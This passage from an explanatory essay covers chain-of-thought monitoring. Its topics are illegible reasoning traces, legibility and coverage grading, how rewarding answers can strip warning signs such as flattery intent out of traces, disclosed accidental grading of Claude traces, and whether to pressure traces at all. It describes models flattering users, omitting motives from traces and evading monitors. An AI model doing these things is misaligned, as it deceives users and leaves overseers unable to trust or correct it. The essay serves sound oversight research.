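But the experiment doesn't show that the strange words carried hidden meaning. Cutting a trace removes everything after that point, including any clear reasoning and the extra computation of writing more tokens. Mendi and Bent found that interrupting a trace changed many decisions even when they put filler in its place. Jose leaves several explanations open, including a hidden code, leftover habits that no longer do anything, and accidents of training.

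### Shorthand or by-product

Researchers disagree about why the odd wording appears. If it works like an expert's shorthand, forcing a model to write ordinary prose could make the model less capable, just as planning in textbook steps would slow down a geometry expert. If it is a by-product of training, a developer could remove it with little or no loss of capability.

There is some evidence that unclear reasoning can be shorthand, like private notes that the writer understands but someone else might not. Many developers give lower rewards for longer traces because every token costs money, and this encourages models to write tersely. AISI found that Astra's writing is more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models, but that people can generally still follow it. Some phrases had no clear meaning, but according to the system card, AISI expects that a reader with the right context would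 understand some of them.

However, some of the apparent shorthand saves no tokens. On logic puzzles about animals, DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes abbreviates "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. Spelling out the words in one such passage reduced it from 92 tokens to 89. The model also occasionally writes a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make that mistake when they type quickly by sound, which a model doesn't do. Both habits look like imitation of hurried human notes in the model's pretraining data rather than a new, more efficient language.

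Neither explanation fits the strangest examples very well. OpenAI's o3 wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Repeating a word doesn't compress anything, and people don't take notes like that. Some people think of this as drift. They suggest that a model's use of words can change gradually when nothing rewards it for staying intelligible, even if the new usage is no more efficient. On that view, each word might still be useful to the model, but a reader would have to learn what it now means.

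People also disagree about how common such text is. Some who have read hundreds of traces from openly released models, including R1, report mostly terse but intelligible reasoning. Others reply that R1 is a poor example of an ungraded model, because DeepSeek-AI trained it on edited traces and rewarded it for staying in one language.

### A fluent trace with a missing step

To monitor a model, a reader needs its trace to be legible and to contain the relevant reasoning. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore score legibility and coverage separately. For example, a trace that isn't in the user's language loses marks for legibility but not for coverage.

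These invented traces for 98 × 102 show how the marks, from 0 to 4, could come apart.

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "I multiply the two numbers carefully and check the result, which is 9,996." | 4 | 0 |
| The full difference-of-squares argument, written in a code | 0 | 4 |
| Long multiplication, written out after the model silently used the shortcut | 4 | 4 |

The first trace is polished but contains no reasoning. The second is complete, but a reader can't use it until someone decodes it. The third, method C from the opening example, gets full marks on both scores because neither depends on how the model found the answer.

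To make such traces less likely, Emmons and colleagues score only traces from problems hard enough for the model to need written reasoning, and only when the answer is right. Traces don't lose marks for wrong turns or repetition, so the rubric doesn't favour tidy reasoning over the messy kind that R1-Zero developed.

They tested their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by deliberately damaging good traces. Rewriting a trace in code or an invented language sharply reduced its legibility score. Deleting paragraphs or the most important step reduced its coverage score, but the legibility score often stayed high. An overseer who checked only legibility would often have missed those deletions.

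The grader gave five models from 2025 average scores of 97% to 99.9% for legibility and 95% to 99.4% for coverage. Results were similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. Nearly all of the models' reasoning on hard problems therefore looked readable and complete.

R1 scored 99.2% for legibility, which seems to conflict with Jose's finding that it often wrote nonsense. The difference may be partly due to which traces were graded. Jose found more illegible text on harder questions, and Emmons and colleagues discarded every trace that led to a wrong answer. The graders may also have applied different standards to strange text.

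A strong grader may also score coverage too generously, because it may fill in a missing step without noticing the gap. Roytburg and colleagues point out that a trace can read coherently while skipping steps that only a strong model can fill in. GPT-OSS-120B scored 96.7% for coverage here and R1 scored 98.1%, but in Roytburg and colleagues' tests, which used other problems, GPT-OSS's traces helped weaker models much less than R1's did.

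Emmons and colleagues offer their scores as a way to track how a developer's decisions affect traces, but they warn that the scores are no substitute for testing models that are trying to evade a monitor.

### How grading answers affects the trace

A natural compromise is to leave the reasoning trace ungraded and reward only what the user sees. DeepSeek-AI did this when it judged only R1's summaries for helpfulness, and OpenAI proposed it for safety. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training on outputs can make a trace less informative, even when the grader never sees the trace.

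The first mechanism is generalisation. The same network produces the trace and the answer, so a model that learns to make its answers look safe may start to make its traces look safe too. Similarly, a person who stops swearing at work might also swear less in their diary.

The second works through the reward. The model writes its answer after its trace, so what it has written affects what comes next. Suppose a developer penalizes answers that flatter the user. In some attempts, the trace includes the sentence "The user is hoping for praise", and 60% of those attempts end in a flattering answer. In the others, only 20% do. If an answer gets a reward of 1 when it doesn't flatter and 0 when it does, the average rewards are:

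traces with the sentence: 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

traces without it: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

Training reinforces whole attempts, so it makes the sentence rarer. The model may flatter less as a result, as the developer wanted. But a fifth of the attempts without the sentence still end in flattery, and anyone reading their traces no longer sees that warning.

The paper introduces two mitigations, one for each mechanism. The first weakens the connection between how a model learns to write answers and how it learns to write traces. The second keeps a penalty for the answer from changing the probability of the trace. Together they gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. Grading only the answer therefore remains a reasonable compromise, but a developer has to separate answers from traces during training as well as hide the traces from the grader.

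Spillover might explain some of the differences between companies' models. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because they don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering. If a model sometimes does its thinking in the answer, rewards for the answer will shape its thinking too. Greenblatt's guess is informed, but the companies keep most of their training methods secret, and no experiment has isolated the cause.

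### Traces that graders saw by mistake

Keeping a trace away from a grader is also harder than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several such failures that Anthropic has disclosed in its system cards and risk reports.

| Claude model | How graders came to see its traces |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether to avoid it |
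| Opus 4.6 | A technical error, in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Another technical error, which affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes |

The last error went unnoticed through the training of several models. It occurred in office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and technology tasks.

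Exposing traces to a grader doesn't establish that the traces changed. The grader may ignore them or reward something harmless about them. Measuring the effect would require training the same model without the error. Greenblatt doubts that these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely heavily on traces, so protecting them was not among the company's main priorities.

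One harm of grading a model's reasoning is that a trace with no sign of bad intent becomes less reassuring to an overseer, because training might have removed the signs. Later models could inherit the problem if a developer trains them to imitate the affected traces.

Redwood Research thinks a simple audit would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty and someone checks 100 at random, the chance of missing every faulty one is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same audit would have only about a 1% chance of finding an error that affected one episode in 10,000. A more thorough check is to change only the trace in an episode and see whether the reward changes. Software could do this for huge numbers of episodes, though it would have to allow for graders whose scores vary even on identical input.

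Redwood Research credits Anthropic for choosing to publish these errors. A developer that published nothing might have made the same mistakes. Outsiders can't tell from reading a trace whether it was graded, so a policy of leaving traces ungraded is only as credible as the developer's checks and disclosures.

### Light pressure or none

One argument for putting some pressure on reasoning traces is that training shapes them even when they aren't graded. Their style depends on the examples the model imitated before reinforcement learning. Rewards for the answer also affect them, as do limits on length, which OpenAI lists as a reason that models might reason less. If a developer already pushes traces to be short, they won't be natural even if the developer applies no other pressure.

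Some kinds of pressure are also much safer than others. DeepSeek-AI's language reward counted words, so a trace that admitted to a guess scored the same as one that didn't, provided both were in the right language. It also cost little accuracy in the languages the model handled well. A reward model trained on people's preferences responds to content, so it could favour traces that leave out a doubt or an awkward motive.

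The main argument for leaving reasoning ungraded is that an unreadable trace at least shows an overseer that something is wrong. The overseer knows the trace can't support a judgment, and can restrict the model or look for other evidence. A clear, plausible trace that omits the model's motive gives no such warning. If a readability reward replaced some unreadable traces with plausible ones that omit the motive, relying on traces would become more dangerous even though they looked better.

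Fixing readability first may also be a mistake. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the trace may lack the information, the information may be there but hard to understand, or the monitor may misread a clear statement. The paper describes the first as especially serious, since even a better monitor can't recover missing information. Astra's decline was mostly of this first kind, and a reward for clear prose wouldn't add the information its traces lacked.

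That paper tries training models to produce traces that help a monitor predict what they do. Monitorability improved across settings, whether or not it had previously degraded, and the paper links the gains to greater faithfulness. This is a more promising target than a pleasant style, because a trace scores well only if it helps someone predict the model's behaviour. But this training still grades the trace, and the paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or a model that adapted to evade the monitor. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, reports disagreement over whether training a model to support oversight changes its behaviour in real use or only in training.

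*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that keeping traces monitorable may require either intervening in training or having a second model translate the traces, as in the solver-and-translator systems. It also proposes that developers test what a model can do without writing a trace, because reasoning that is never written down can't be monitored, however traces are graded.

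On this evidence, mechanical rewards for form, such as staying in the user's language, seem a reasonable risk when traces are drifting. Rewarding reasoning because graders like it seems too risky, at least for a developer who intends to rely on the traces for oversight. The evidence is incomplete even for mechanical rewards, because DeepSeek-AI's controlled test of its language reward compared accuracy and language mixing but not how much a monitor could learn from the traces. A developer could fill that gap by training two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without, and then comparing them on a monitorability test not used in training.
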